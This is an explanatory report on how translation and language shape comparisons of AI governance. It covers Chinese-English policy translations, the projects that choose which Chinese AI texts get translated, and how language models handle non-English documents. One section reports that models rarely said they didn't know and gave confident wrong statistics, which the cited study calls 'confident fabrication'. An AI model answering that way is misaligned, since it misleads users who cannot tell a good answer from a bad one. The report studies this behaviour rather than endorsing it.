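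More than half of the documents contained at least one difference, and almost half contained a difference of degree or substance. Minor differences averaged two per document in 2013 and had nearly disappeared by 2019. Differences of degree averaged three per report to a Communist Party congress and about one for every two documents elsewhere, except in Xi Jinping's domestic speeches, which had none. Judging by the percentages Mokry reports, she found about 38 differences of substance, or roughly two for every five documents.

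In 70 percent of the substantive differences, the Chinese signals more ambition to depart from existing international rules than the English. The Chinese version of the report to the 2017 party congress describes plans to accelerate the transformation of global governance, while in the English version China has only encouraged its evolution. The Chinese also tends to have stronger verbs, although "build" in Mokry's own example seems blunter than the original. She judges that 91 percent of the substantive differences and 68 percent of the differences of degree change the intentions China appears to signal.

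The 70 percent amounts to about 27 passages, and sorting them takes judgement. Mokry has published her data, so others can sort the passages differently. Some of the pattern could come from ordinary shortening. She found that the Chinese versions tend to be more detailed, so an English version that trims details will lose ambitious ones along with the rest. Shortening might explain why Xi's 2015 account of developing countries gaining power is missing from the English version of a speech to Latin American leaders, but it can't explain how "accelerate the transformation" became "encouraged the evolution".

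According to MultiLingual's *Beijing English Translations Spark Diplomatic Debate*, Mokry also stresses that the translations preserved the core policy objectives. A comparison that only records which topics a government mentions would therefore lose little by using the official English. But a comparison that ranks governments by how much they want to change international rules would probably place China too low. The finding should apply best to China's proposals for global AI governance, which are also foreign policy statements, and less well to technical standards.

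### When the English is harsher than the Chinese

Translators outside China can introduce the opposite error. In November 2020 the US State Department's Policy Planning Staff published *The Elements of the China Challenge*, which argues that Beijing seeks global hegemony. Its first major quotation comes from a 2013 speech by Xi, which the party journal *Qiushi* printed in part in 2019. The department translates Xi as wanting "a future where we will win the initiative and have the dominant position."

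The Chinese slogan is 赢得主动、赢得优势、赢得未来. In *Translation Matters*, the Harvard political scientist Johnston translates it literally as "win the initiative, win the advantage, win the future" and points out that the Chinese punctuation between the phrases separates items in a list. The department's translation made the future the time when the other two are won, so the sentence ends with dominance instead of the future. Dictionaries allow "dominant position" for 优势, but China's official translations of the slogan tend to use "advantage". About a quarter of the Chinese newspaper articles that use the slogan also put the items in a different order, which would be odd if each step led to the next.

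Johnston then looked at where else the slogan appears. Writers had used it to encourage high technology in Hunan province, the fight against Covid-19 and efforts to make young officials less lazy. Only one of 381 articles on Xi's diplomatic thought contained it. The slogan is therefore unlikely to be code for a plan to dominate the world, though a stock phrase can still have a specific meaning in a particular speech. Johnston argues that the passage in question concerns socialism inside China. Its wording about a socialism "superior to capitalism" goes back to Deng Xiaoping, who in 1987 was talking about ending poverty.

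With "advantage" restored, Xi still urges the party to build a better system than capitalism and come out ahead, and an advantage is normally an advantage over somebody. But he no longer announces that China will dominate. The paper's overall claim about China still has support from the other party texts and speeches it cites, and Johnston doesn't set out to refute it. The correction does more to weaken the paper's account of where China's ambitions come from, because Johnston finds that this speech is the main evidence for that account.

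The phrase did more damage outside the paper. Hal Brands, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, quoted it when he wrote that debates about China's intentions were growing stale. A former American representative in Taiwan used it to argue that China intends to impose its socialism around the world. Quotations of the same translation are not independent evidence of China's intentions.

*Stabilizing the U.S.-China Rivalry* (Mazarr, Kerrigan and Lenain, 2025), published by the think tank RAND in October 2025, studies such readings. The South China Morning Post reported on it that month, in an article republished by Pearls and Irritations as *‘Hawkish’ interpretations rise as US-China discourse gets lost in translation*. RAND has since withdrawn the study "for further review", within a couple of days according to The Wire's *The Many Blunders of Trump’s China Policy*. RAND's notice gives no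 reason, so the withdrawal doesn't show that the study is wrong about the Chinese language, but its examples have to be judged on their own merits.

English translations of Chinese policy texts vary a lot in quality. Mazarr and colleagues object to "magic weapon" for *fabao* (法宝), which party leaders have used for their methods of gaining influence. They note that the characters mean "magic treasure" and that Xi has also applied the word to economic reform. They are right that the word itself doesn't mean "weapon", though Mao used it in 1939 for three strategies, one of which was armed struggle. They also object to "offensive moves" for *xianshouqi* (先手棋), a board-game term that President Hu Jintao used in 2009 when he told ambassadors to be more active. One of their alternatives, "preemptive moves", is unlikely to reassure readers who follow defence policy, because "preemptive" also describes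 military strikes.

Their weakest example is *zhuanzheng gongju* (专政工具), which Xi said the Soviet leadership had lacked when it fell. Matt Pottinger, a former American deputy national security adviser, and two co-authors translated it as "tools of dictatorship". Mazarr and colleagues prefer "tools of executive power and control", but they concede in a footnote that *zhuanzheng* is commonly translated as "dictatorship" in the constitutional phrase "people's democratic dictatorship". Here the hawkish translation is also the standard one, and the milder version obscures the reference to dictatorship. A fourth dispute is more about interpretation than translation. Everyone accepts that Xi called the struggle with the West "very sharp", but they disagree about whether a military textbook took this to mean violent.

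The newspaper also gives a clearer example, from 2023, when Xi spoke to Vladimir Putin about changes unseen in a century as he left the Kremlin. Pottinger and Mike Gallagher, a former congressman, quoted him as saying "we are the ones driving these changes together". The newspaper suggests that he said something closer to "Let's work together to promote" them, which is a proposal rather than a boast. It also notes that the recording doesn't capture the full conversation.

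### Two versions for two audiences

In January 2025 China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, spoke by phone with Marco Rubio, the new US secretary of state. According to the Chinese statement, Wang told Rubio *hao zi wei zhi* (好自为之). As a warning, the idiom means roughly that you had better behave or face the consequences. The official English translation was "I hope you will act accordingly". MultiLingual reports that Reuters chose "conduct yourself well" and Bloomberg "conduct yourself properly". Rubio denied that Wang had warned him and accused Beijing of playing games. At his confirmation hearing, he had already called Beijing's English translations "never right" and told officials to read the originals.

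Anyone who read the original would have known what the ministry told Chinese readers, but not what Rubio heard. A press statement isn't a transcript, and the interpreter may have used words closer to the official English. If so, Wang could have sounded stern to Chinese readers without Rubio noticing a threat.

Bell (2022), of the University of Technology Sydney, argues more generally that the ministry writes its Chinese statements more for people in China, so the English can sometimes be a better guide to the diplomatic message. If so, a comparison of AI governance should use the Chinese to find out what companies in China must do, and the English to find out what China wants other governments to hear. Differences between the two versions are also evidence of how the government addresses each audience.

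Some differences are just mistakes. Mokry cites a ministry translator who says that colleagues weigh every word repeatedly, whereas Bell finds the ministry's translations uneven. The English version of TC260's framework is less careful. Its contents page has "secondary safety risks" in one heading and "derivative safety risks" in another for the same Chinese term (衍生安全风险), and an English reader could easily take these for two kinds of risk. The page also misspells "management". Official translators have also made Beijing sound worse than it wished. Melbourne Asia Review's *The potential risks of standardising China’s translated foreign affairs discourse* gives the example of *xuanchuan* (宣传), the government's word for its publicity work, which it used to translate literally as "propaganda".

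A single odd phrase is weak evidence of intent, much weaker than a run of changes in the same direction. TC260 uses "safety" in the English title of the framework and "security" in that of the standard. The difference could reflect two audiences, since the committee published a complete English text only for the framework. The standard could also just be following the name of its series, "Cybersecurity Technology", and two titles aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

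### Checks that work

The easiest way to check an official English translation is to compare it with the Chinese. Mokry ran the Chinese texts through Google Translate and DeepL and compared the results with the official English. Both tools revealed every difference of degree that she had found by hand. DeepL revealed 97.4 percent of the substantive differences and Google Translate 94.7 percent, which would be 37 and 36 out of 38. Both missed one in a passage about past humiliation, where the Chinese describes China as a "great power" (大国) and the official English has "a country".

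So a researcher who knows no Chinese can locate most of the passages that need an expert. It is less clear how many false alarms they would have to sort through, because Mokry tested the tools on differences she already knew about. The tools also can't resolve the ambiguity of *anquan*, since they too have to pick an English word. Keeping the translator's notes with the text helps, because CSET explains in a note why it wrote "safety". According to AGORA, its copies of translations may omit such notes.

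A second check is to have two people translate the important passages independently, without seeing the official English. Where they disagree, the word needs a note. For politically important translations, Johnston suggests going further, through double-blind review or a shared site where language experts can comment. He also proposes that authors list alternative translations in an appendix and explain their choice. This would take very little work, and it would have shown "advantage" to everyone who read the State Department's paper.

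Translating back works well for catching some errors. Someone who hasn't seen the original translates the English into Chinese, and the team compares the two Chinese texts. "Dominant position" would probably fail because, as Johnston notes, Chinese would normally add the characters for "position" (地位), which Xi's phrase doesn't have. But "safety requirements" and "security requirements" both go back into Chinese as 安全要求, so either English title of the AI standard would pass. German, one of the languages that Schwab and colleagues checked by translating back, has the same problem because *Sicherheit* also covers both meanings.

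For words like these, a team should record the original term in the dataset and code each passage by the harm it describes. In the Chinese standard, a leak of training data would count as security, a badly wrong medical answer would count as safety, and incitement against the state would need its own category. If some passages remain unclear, the team can count them both ways and should publish the resulting range. For example, if 10 of 40 Chinese documents are clearly about safety and another 12 mention only *anquan*, the share concerned with safety is between 25 and 55 percent.

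## Who translates AI policy and what they choose

A handful of projects choose many of the Chinese AI policy texts that are translated for English readers, and their choices can give a distorted picture even if every sentence is accurate. *The discursive construction of China in US institutional translation (1979–2025)* compares 335 Chinese texts with their English versions in Interpret: China, an archive at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington. The study argues that the archive, which promises "objective understanding", shapes readers' idea of China more through its curation of texts than through differences between the Chinese and the English.

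### The main projects

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, lets readers of his newsletter ChinAI vote on what he translates. For the issue titled *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, they overwhelmingly picked a report from CAICT, a think tank under China's industry ministry. Ding had hoped they would pick an article called "The People who Resist AI". He translated half of the report's slides for that issue and asked for volunteers to help with the full text. The vote is unusually open, but it favours what readers of policy newsletters like.

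CSET, the Georgetown centre that translated the generative AI standard, works more like a translation service, and anyone can request a translation through a public form. An outside company, Etcetera Language Group, translates the standards. Ben Murphy, whose CSET profile mentions a 14-year career at the CIA, edits them. According to CSET's *2025 Annual Report* (2026), the largest donors that year were Google.org and an individual, Craig Falls. Their gifts support CSET as a whole, so they don't show who influences the choice of texts. The centre's focus on national security probably influences that choice.

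Stanford's DigiChina has published translations and analysis of Chinese technology policy since 2017, but its recent output is mostly commentary. None of the six items featured on its home page, which include a lexicon entry and an expert forum, is a full translation (DigiChina, 2025). Interpret: China has a more explicitly strategic purpose. CSIS modelled it on American efforts to understand the Soviet leadership during the Cold War, according to Moriyasu (2023). A smaller project, the Center for Strategic Translation, looks for documents of "historic or strategic value".

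The other two projects mostly summarise. Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organisation that also tests models for dangerous capabilities, publishes *AI Safety in China*, the newsletter that reported on AI safety in the Five-Year Plan. SESEC, the EU-backed office, writes notes on Chinese standards.

| Project | Who pays | Known output | Latest confirmed activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChinAI | Readers, voluntarily | 351 issues | Spring 2026 |
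| CSET | Foundations, companies and individuals | About 660 translations | Autumn 2026 |
| DigiChina | Mainly the Ford Foundation | More than 80 translations and analyses at an early count | May 2026 |
| Interpret: China | Unclear | At least 335 translations | 2025 |
| Concordia AI | Unclear | 31 regular briefs, plus reports | October 2026 |
| SESEC | EU-backed | Unclear | Autumn 2025 or later |

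CSET and Concordia AI were clearly still active in late 2026, and the others may have been too. DigiChina's figure comes from an undated interview, Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Q&A with Graham Webster of the Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance*, so the total is probably higher now. DigiChina's latest confirmed item is *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, another expert forum.

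The CSET total is an estimate based on the running numbers in its file names. A translation from November 2023 is number 574 and one from May 2026 is number 661. If CSET skips no numbers, it added almost three translations a month between those dates.

These projects also share people. *China x AI Reference list* (Wagner, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) recommends work from ChinAI, CSET, DigiChina and Concordia AI to newcomers. Gabriel Wagner also writes Concordia AI's briefs, and Ding commented on a draft of the list. Helen Toner, who became CSET's interim director in 2025, translated an interview for ChinAI in 2019. People who know each other's work can catch each other's mistakes, but most newcomers will also miss any document that this small group overlooks.

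### One standard's route into English

The generative AI standard with two English titles went through four Chinese versions, and CSET translated all of them. The second was a technical document that TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee, released on 29 February 2024. SESEC's *China Issued the Technical Document on Basic Security Requirements* summarises the document but gives the release date as 4 March. CSET published a full translation on 4 April, and AGORA copied it into its archive.

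*Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a Western report from late 2024, then cited the translation in a footnote. The report looks for Chinese institutions that do similar work to the American and British AI safety institutes, and recommends TC260 as a contact on standards. The original document had appeared on a Chinese committee's website less than a year earlier.

The same report shows why it matters which version a researcher reads. The first draft, TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* (2023), mentioned long-term risks such as AI deception and the production of biological weapons, but the later draft of the national standard did not. A researcher who relied on CSET's first translation would wrongly think the drafters still included these risks. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* avoids this mistake by citing the Chinese notice for the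 later draft.

The final version took much longer to reach English readers. China issued it on 25 April 2025, and TC260 put it online on 30 June. That summer, Wagner, Siddiqui and colleagues called it China's most comprehensive standard on AI safety and security, but they could only link to the Chinese text and warn that CSET's translation was of an early draft. The standard took effect on 1 November, and CSET dates its English version 28 May 2026, almost seven months later.

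### Which texts have to wait

One might expect translators to favour texts about frontier risk or rivalry with the United States, and to ignore routine standards and provincial rules. CSET's *Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* (2025) gives Chinese and English dates for five texts, which allows a small test of this. The table adds the first draft and final version of the generative AI standard, and a framework that TC260 itself published in English.

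| Text | Available in Chinese | Available in English | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI requirements, first draft | 11 October 2023 | 8 November 2023 | 4 weeks |
| Generative AI requirements, technical document | 29 February 2024 | 4 April 2024 | 5 weeks |
| Generative AI requirements, draft national standard | 17 May 2024 | 5 December 2024 | Over 6 months |
| Generative AI requirements, final national standard | 30 June 2025 | 28 May 2026 | 11 months |
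| Guidelines for setting AI standards | 2 July 2024 | 1 October 2025 | 15 months |
| Data annotation, draft standard | 3 April 2024 | 28 October 2025 | Almost 19 months |
| Training data, draft standard | 3 April 2024 | 7 November 2025 | 19 months |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 | 15 September 2025 | Same release | None |

The most technical texts took the longest to reach English readers. China had issued final versions of the annotation and training data standards in April 2025, so the drafts English readers received were already out of date. This was partly outside CSET's control. By December 2025 it still hadn't found a public copy of either final text, and it complained that China's standards body often withholds new standards for months. The wait for the final generative AI standard is also less surprising because English readers already had three earlier versions.

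So translators do cover routine standards, but late. They also cover some local rules, such as the AI regulations from Shanghai and Shenzhen that CSET has translated. Both cities are major technology centres, though, so these translations don't show that a poorer inland province would get the same attention.

CSET's recent choices are less dramatic than the theory predicts. Its publication lists from mid-2026 and autumn 2026 contain ten translations of Chinese texts. Seven concern education, data, industry or the use of AI in government. Two concern safety or ethics reviews, and one is a press release rejecting American accusations that Chinese companies copied American models. One of the seven, an electronics plan, also covers supply chain security, which gives the theory some support.

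The preference for frontier risk and rivalry is much clearer in Concordia AI's newsletter. Of the twelve posts at the top of its archive, dated from May to October 2026, eight mention frontier AI, loss of control or talks with the United States in their headline or subheading. None of the twelve names a provincial rule there. Headlines are a rough measure, since a post about a summit can also discuss school curricula, and a newsletter about AI safety would naturally cover frontier risks. But a researcher who treated the newsletter as a sample of Chinese AI policy would get a skewed result.

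zh-ai-community's *China AI Policy*, an online index of official documents, lists proposed export restrictions on 16 October and State Council guidance on AI and employment a week later. Concordia AI led its 29 October brief with the export restrictions and put "AI's employment impact" at the end of the subheading. That order makes sense for readers who worry about open models, but someone studying State Council employment policy would have preferred the reverse.

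The index is also selective, even though it provides English summaries of documents that have no translation. It contains 40 documents from 2017 to October 2026. It includes no provincial or city regulations and omits the emergency plan that mentions AI once. It includes versions 1.0 and 3.0 of TC260's safety framework but not 2.0, and the 2024 technical document on generative AI but not the national standard that followed. Only two entries are labeled "Safety".

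After a translation appears, news outlets choose whether to cover it. Digital Watch's *China AI ethics draft translated by Georgetown's CSET* reports on draft Chinese rules for ethics reviews, with the translation itself as the news. CSET therefore influences when the English-language press covers a Chinese policy, as well as whether researchers can read it.

### English versions from China

TC260 can avoid waiting for outside translators by publishing in English itself. It did so with its *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), which SESEC republished with a disclaimer that the English text came from the committee. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* notes that version 2.0 also came out in Chinese and English.

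The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, published an analysis of version 2.0 of the framework a month after its release and described TC260 as China's most influential AI standards body. Concordia AI covered version 3.0 within nine days. English readers got the framework, which is voluntary, immediately. They waited 11 months for the generative AI standard, which has more practical force because officials use it to register and test services.

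TC260 may have had good reasons to translate the framework and not the standard. The framework discusses international cooperation and is presented as part of China's Global AI Governance Initiative, so an English version is an obvious choice, while the standard mainly concerns companies that operate in China. But a comparison that uses only official English texts will represent China mostly through what its institutions wanted foreigners to read.

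Chinese universities publish in English too, with different priorities from Concordia AI's. *Global AI Innovative Governance* (2026) is a new serial from a Fudan University centre in Shanghai that has strong support from the city government. Fudan's president, Jin Li, writes that the serial should advance "a Chinese approach to AI governance" that can be part of international dialogue.

The first issue has eight articles. Two have "Global South" in their titles, one covers debates at the United Nations and another criticises the EU's digital sovereignty strategy. No title mentions frontier AI or loss of control. None of Concordia AI's twelve headlines mentions the Global South. Both organisations are Chinese and write for foreign readers, whose idea of what "China" cares about could depend heavily on which one they follow.

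### What Chinese readers see of Western AI safety

Chinese media select from Western writing as well. In *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse*, Duff (2026) studied 61 mainland sources that discussed four essays on superintelligent AI. Duff, a British diplomat on sabbatical, did the research as a fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI.

The essays were *Situational Awareness*, which argues for an American "Manhattan Project" to stay ahead; *Superintelligence Strategy*, which discusses how states might deter each other from building superintelligent AI; *AI 2027*, a scenario in which the United States and China race each other; and *The Adolescence of Technology*, by Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic. Six Chinese articles covered *Superintelligence Strategy*, thirteen covered *Situational Awareness*, and more than twenty covered each of the other two.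 Duff estimates that the coverage of each of those two had over a million readers.

Chinese outlets passed on the warnings about AI largely intact. AI Era, an account with millions of followers on the messaging app WeChat, summarised Amodei's essay the day after publication and compared AI's power to a sword of Damocles. Duff describes the overall response as serious and sympathetic, but 85 percent of the sources took no position on the essays' content. The coverage is good evidence that Chinese readers can learn about these arguments, but much weaker evidence that they accept them.

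Only 43 percent of the sources mentioned competition between the United States and China, a central theme of all four essays. The share was 60 percent for *AI 2027* and 18 percent for Amodei's essay. Short summaries have to leave things out, so the omission isn't always deliberate.

Wall Street News, a Chinese financial outlet, translated almost all of Amodei's essay but dropped the paragraph that singles out the Chinese Communist Party as a threat. A recruitment firm's translation replaced the party's name with "large state entities". Readers of these versions could read Amodei's general warning about authoritarian misuse of AI without learning which government it was mainly about.

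Because the originals are freely accessible in China and some outlets did discuss the passages about China, Duff thinks contributors and editors probably made these cuts themselves. The reason may be self-censorship, or that readers of technology news care more about new technology than about geopolitics. The second explanation fits omissions from a brief summary better than a missing paragraph in a nearly complete translation.

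Cuts of this kind are harder to notice than a missing document. An English reader who looks for the Chinese annotation standard and can't find it knows that something is missing, but a Chinese reader of the Wall Street News version would have to compare it with the original to find out.

### Languages other than Chinese

CSET has also translated Russian AI policies and Israeli rules on screening foreign investment, which fit its interest in security. The other five projects cover China by design. It is unclear whether anyone does comparable work for policy texts in Arabic, Portuguese, Spanish, French, Hindi, Swahili or Indonesian. A university in Cairo or Jakarta could easily run such a project without it appearing in an American archive, so the lack of a well-known example doesn't prove that none exists.

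The need for translation also differs between languages. The central governments of India and Kenya publish much of their policy in English, so translations from Hindi or Swahili would probably add more about public debate than about national law. Some researchers, such as Silva, already read Spanish and Portuguese texts directly. Translation from French, Arabic and Indonesian seems likely to help most, since Silva excluded texts available only in those languages.

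A team that matched CSET's pace of three translations a month would have more than 100 documents after three years, which would probably cover much of one country's AI policy. Funding may be harder than the translation itself, because American donors have a clearer strategic reason to pay for translations of a rival's plans than for an Indonesian labour ministry's guidance.

### Does machine translation change this?

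Machine translation has made the wait matter much less. A researcher could have put the final generative AI standard through a translation tool on the day it went online, 11 months before CSET's version. The same tools would let a Chinese reader compare Amodei's original with the Wall Street News translation and find the missing paragraph.

Some translators already rely on language models. *Strengthening Translation Capacity in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Li, 2026) discusses what AI means for the profession, and its English version carries the note "Translated by ChatGPT, edited by Sinocism.com". Sinocism, a newsletter on China, still had to pick the article and check the translation. Wagner, Siddiqui and colleagues warn that machine translation can't explain why party officials chose a particular word, which is one reason to keep a human editor.

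Finding the right document is harder to automate than translating it. In 2025 Ding, who reads Chinese, reviewed CAICT's safety tests and concluded that they had narrowed and focused heavily on false answers. In ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, he acknowledged that he had missed detailed tests of 15 coding models, two of which CAICT rated high risk. A better translation tool wouldn't have prevented the mistake, because he hadn't seen the results.

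A team could now translate every document in the State Council's gazette and ask a language model which ones mention AI, whatever their titles. This search would probably find the emergency plan. It would miss CAICT's tests unless the team also included CAICT's publications, and it couldn't find a standard that TC260 hadn't yet put online.

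## How language models read and behave outside English

A team that uses a language model to read a whole government gazette needs to know how often the model misreads documents, and whether it does so more often in some languages than others. Language models are also the subject of many AI policies. A chatbot can be fairly safe in English and much less safe in Albanian, and researchers comparing AI policies will have little to report about the difference if nobody has tested for it.

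### Models that sort policy documents

In *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2025), Mylius, Slattery and colleagues from MIT and CSET used a language model to classify more than 950 documents from AGORA, a mostly American archive of AI rules, by the risks and industries they cover. According to CSET, the researchers first compared five models with six human reviewers on six documents, then chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the full set.

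CSET's summary doesn't give the languages of the six documents or how often models and reviewers agreed. All six may well have been in English, like most of the archive. In that case, the trial is some evidence of how well a model codes English texts, but not of how well it reads Chinese, Arabic or Portuguese.

Six documents are also a small sample. A model that gets 39 percent of documents wrong would still get all six right about one time in twenty. The actual comparison was more detailed, because each document requires many separate judgements, but a model that misunderstands a document will tend to get several of those judgements wrong at once. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, which runs the project, is still working on a systematic validation and relies on spot checks in the meantime.

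The MIT AI Risk Initiative has found that the model tends to credit a document with covering a risk when the text merely contains governance-related language. This error probably favours documents written in the usual vocabulary of AI policy over, for example, a notice that tells forecasters to warn fishing crews about uncertainty.

The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) extended the work to more than 1,000 documents. The risks covered by the fewest documents include centralised power, environmental harm and the welfare of AI systems. This finding mainly describes American federal documents, so it does not show that governments worldwide neglect concentrated power, which is close to what Anthony and colleagues consider a key risk for the Global South.

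Models can be good at this kind of work. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, used GPT-5.2 to decide whether passages from company documents acknowledged any risk from AI. The study measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. The model's agreement with individual human coders ranged from 0.64 to 0.88, while the coders' agreement with each other ranged from 0.43 to 0.72. For this task, replacing a second human coder with the model would probably not have made the results less consistent.

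It is easier to tell whether a passage mentions any risk than to tell which risk it means. In the study, a person reviewed the model's classifications, the quoted evidence and the original documents before deciding which risks each company had acknowledged. Teams working in several languages could do the same, but they would need reviewers who can read the originals.

They would also need to report agreement separately for each language, because a high overall figure can hide poor agreement in some languages. Suppose a model codes 95 percent of 900 English documents correctly but only 70 percent of 50 documents in other languages. Its overall accuracy is almost 94 percent, even though it got 15 of the 50 wrong. If those 50 are the corpus's only documents from a dozen countries, the profiles of some of those countries will mostly reflect coding errors.

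AGORA uses a language model more cautiously. Emerging Technology Observatory's *Documentation* explains that a model drafts summaries, which carry a warning until a person has reviewed them. AGORA's staff may later let a model propose thematic tags too, and they are seeking funding to cover more languages. If both happen, the model will propose tags for texts in languages that fewer annotators can check.

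### Asking a model about a country

Instead of reading the documents, some researchers ask a model how many AI laws a country has passed or how much AI research it publishes. In *Benchmarking Open-Weight Foundation Models for Global AI Technical Governance*, Hung (2026) tested how reliable the answers are. The study used 2025 versions of four models that anyone can download: Llama 4 Maverick from the American company Meta, Mistral Large 3 from France, and Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3 from China.

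Hung took the correct answers from a public database of AI statistics, using 18 indicators such as AI publications, AI patents and the share of computer science graduates who are women. These gave about 2,990 data points, each for one country, one indicator and one year between 2010 and 2023. Hung phrased each question in three ways and put every version to all four models, for a total of 35,880 questions. An answer within 10 percent of the true value counted as correct.

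The models got 27.4 percent right and gave a wrong figure 71.8 percent of the time. They replied that they didn't know less than 0.1 percent of the time, although the basic question asked for a number only "if the information is available to you". Hung calls the wrong figures "confident fabrication". The label is a little harsh, since it also covers an answer 15 percent off, which would be good enough for many purposes. But users couldn't tell a good answer from a bad one by its tone.

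Mistral's model did best, with 61.2 percent of its answers wrong, and Meta's did worst, with 85.1 percent. Wrong answers fell from 75.9 percent for the direct question to 67.0 percent when the question asked how a country compared with its regional average. The Chinese models as a group were no more or less accurate than the Western ones.

Hung expected the models to do worse on countries that appear less often in their training data. Instead, they did best on Africa.

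| Region | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Africa | 35.1% |
| Americas | 30.2% |
| Asia | 28.1% |
| Europe | 24.4% |
| Oceania | 23.5% |

Hung doesn't conclude that the models know more about Africa, and offers two other explanations. One is that a 10 percent margin favours small numbers. In Hung's example, a poor country published 44 papers and the model's answer of 40 counts as right, while the United States published 15,000 and an answer of 12,000 counts as wrong. But the first answer is 9 percent off and the second 20 percent, so the first is a better guess. A 10 percent margin often makes small numbers harder. If a country has passed four laws, answers of three and five are both 25 percent off, and for any whole number from one to nine only the exact figure counts as right.

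Zero differs from other answers because it is easy to guess. If India passed only one AI law in ten years, as the AI Index reports, zero is the right answer for at least nine of those years. A model that answers zero for every country it has little data on would appear well informed.

Hung doesn't report how many of the true values were zero, but we can work out how many it would take to explain the gap. Suppose the European questions included no zeros, and the models got 24.4 percent of all other questions right on both continents. If they always got the zeros right, zeros would have to make up about 14 percent of the African questions:

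0.14 × 100 + 0.86 × 24.4 ≈ 35

If they got only 70 percent of the zeros right, the share would have to be about 23 percent.

The indicator for the number of AI laws probably can't account for that many zeros alone. It covers 124 countries in a single year, or about 4 percent of all data points. References to AI in parliaments cover 80 countries and add less than 3 percent. Both shares will be somewhat higher for Africa, since several other indicators barely cover it. The patent indicator could add more zeros because it covers 115 countries and has figures from all six years, provided the database records a zero when a country has no patents. Zeros could explain the whole gap only if they are also common among the patent or publication figures.

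Hung's other explanation, that the database holds different kinds of facts about different regions, is more convincing. For instance, the two indicators on security breaches cover about 36 countries, mostly in Europe and almost none in the Global South. The models therefore answered a different mix of questions about each continent. After adjusting statistically for the theme of each question, Hung still finds that the odds of a wrong answer were about half as high for Africa as for Europe. But a theme can mix easy and hard questions. "Regulation", the theme on which the models did best (42.2 percent correct), includes both the number of AI laws passed and a yes-or-no question about whether a country has an AI strategy.

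The database is public, so someone could compare the continents one indicator at a time and leave out the zeros. Until then, the result doesn't support the idea that models know less about Africa, or show that they know more. It also can't show how well models perform in other languages, because Hung's question template is in English.

The models did worst on "Safety", answering 1.8 percent of questions correctly. Meta's model got none of its 342 safety questions right and Alibaba's Qwen3 got one. The benchmark measures safety by the computing power used to train a country's models and by the models' size, with data on only 22 countries for the first and 25 for the second. These figures show who builds large models, not who prevents harm from them, and countries that build none mostly have no safety data. The low scores show that language models are very bad at recalling enormous and obscure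 numbers, not that they know almost nothing about AI safety around the world.

The practical lesson for a governance comparison is to give the model the documents instead of relying on its memory. Hung's results don't show how well a model reads a document it is given.

### Why some languages work less well

Models learn mainly from internet text, which contains far more English than Khmer or Wolof. *Lost in the Tower of Babel* (Mukherjee, Meng and Anastasopoulos, 2026) argues that models' skill in languages other than English is largely a by-product. The paper tests five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, in 203 languages.

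Each model was asked, in 20 differently worded English prompts, which languages it supports. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 each named 187 languages across the 20 prompts, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite named 18. Llama 4 Maverick named between one and 183 depending on the wording, and English was the only language that Llama both named and wrote recognisably every time. Asking a model whether it can read Amharic is therefore not a reliable way to find out.

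The researchers also gave the models practical tasks, such as telling a short story, translating and writing code from instructions in each language. The models were allowed to decline tasks they couldn't do reliably, but they typically attempted more than 94 percent and got far fewer right. Some of the errors may have come from the instructions, which the team translated into 202 languages with an older translation model.

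For languages with plenty of digital text, the gap in basic fluency has mostly closed. Mukherjee and colleagues asked five models for longer pieces in 141 languages, and all five reliably wrote in the requested language when it was among the best-resourced. The models differed clearly only in the two groups of languages with the least text. These models date from early 2026 or before, and newer ones may do better. But writing in the right language doesn't guarantee accuracy, since a fluent summary of a Portuguese law can still get the law wrong.

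GPT-5.4 scored 45.5 out of 100 when translating into English and 35.4 when translating from English, on a measure of overlap with a reference translation. Scores for different target languages aren't strictly comparable, so the gap is only a rough guide. It does suggest that translating foreign rules for a comparison written in English is easier than translating American rules for a ministry that wants to read them in its own language.

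Part of the difference arises before the model processes a sentence. Software first splits the text into tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words or single characters. The list of possible tokens favours languages with a lot of text, so a common English word is often one token while a word in a rarer language breaks into several. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (Shah, Singh and colleagues, 2026) calls the average number of tokens per word "fertility" and cites earlier research which found that high fertility makes models less accurate and more expensive to run.

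Companies usually charge by the token, so the cost is easy to calculate. The table uses invented but plausible numbers for the same law in two languages, priced at $3 per million tokens. The second language expresses more in each word, so its version has fewer words.

| | English | Other language |
|---|---|---|
| Words in the law | 10,000 | 8,000 |
| Tokens per word | 1.3 | 5 |
| Tokens in the law | 13,000 | 40,000 |
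| Cost of reading it once | 3.9 cents | 12 cents |
| Cost of reading 1,000 such laws | $39 | $120 |
| Laws that fit into 200,000 tokens | 15 | 5 |

The last row matters more than the extra $81, which won't stop a research team. A model can take in only so many tokens at once, and with a limit of 200,000 it can compare 15 English laws side by side but only five in the other language. The cost also grows with use. A health ministry whose chatbot handles ten million conversations a year, at 1,000 tokens each, would pay $30,000 in English and about $92,000 in the other language. A ministry that can't afford this may offer the service in English or choose a cheaper, weaker model.

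Models trained mostly on English also seem to process other languages partly through English. In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) examined four open models from 2024. A model processes text in a series of layers, each of which produces long lists of numbers, and researchers can check which word the numbers in a middle layer most resemble. When Llama 3.1 was completing a French sentence about a boat on a lake, the numbers in its middle layers resembled the English words "water", "lake" and "sun" before the model produced the French ones. This did not happen with grammatical words such as *du* and *le*.

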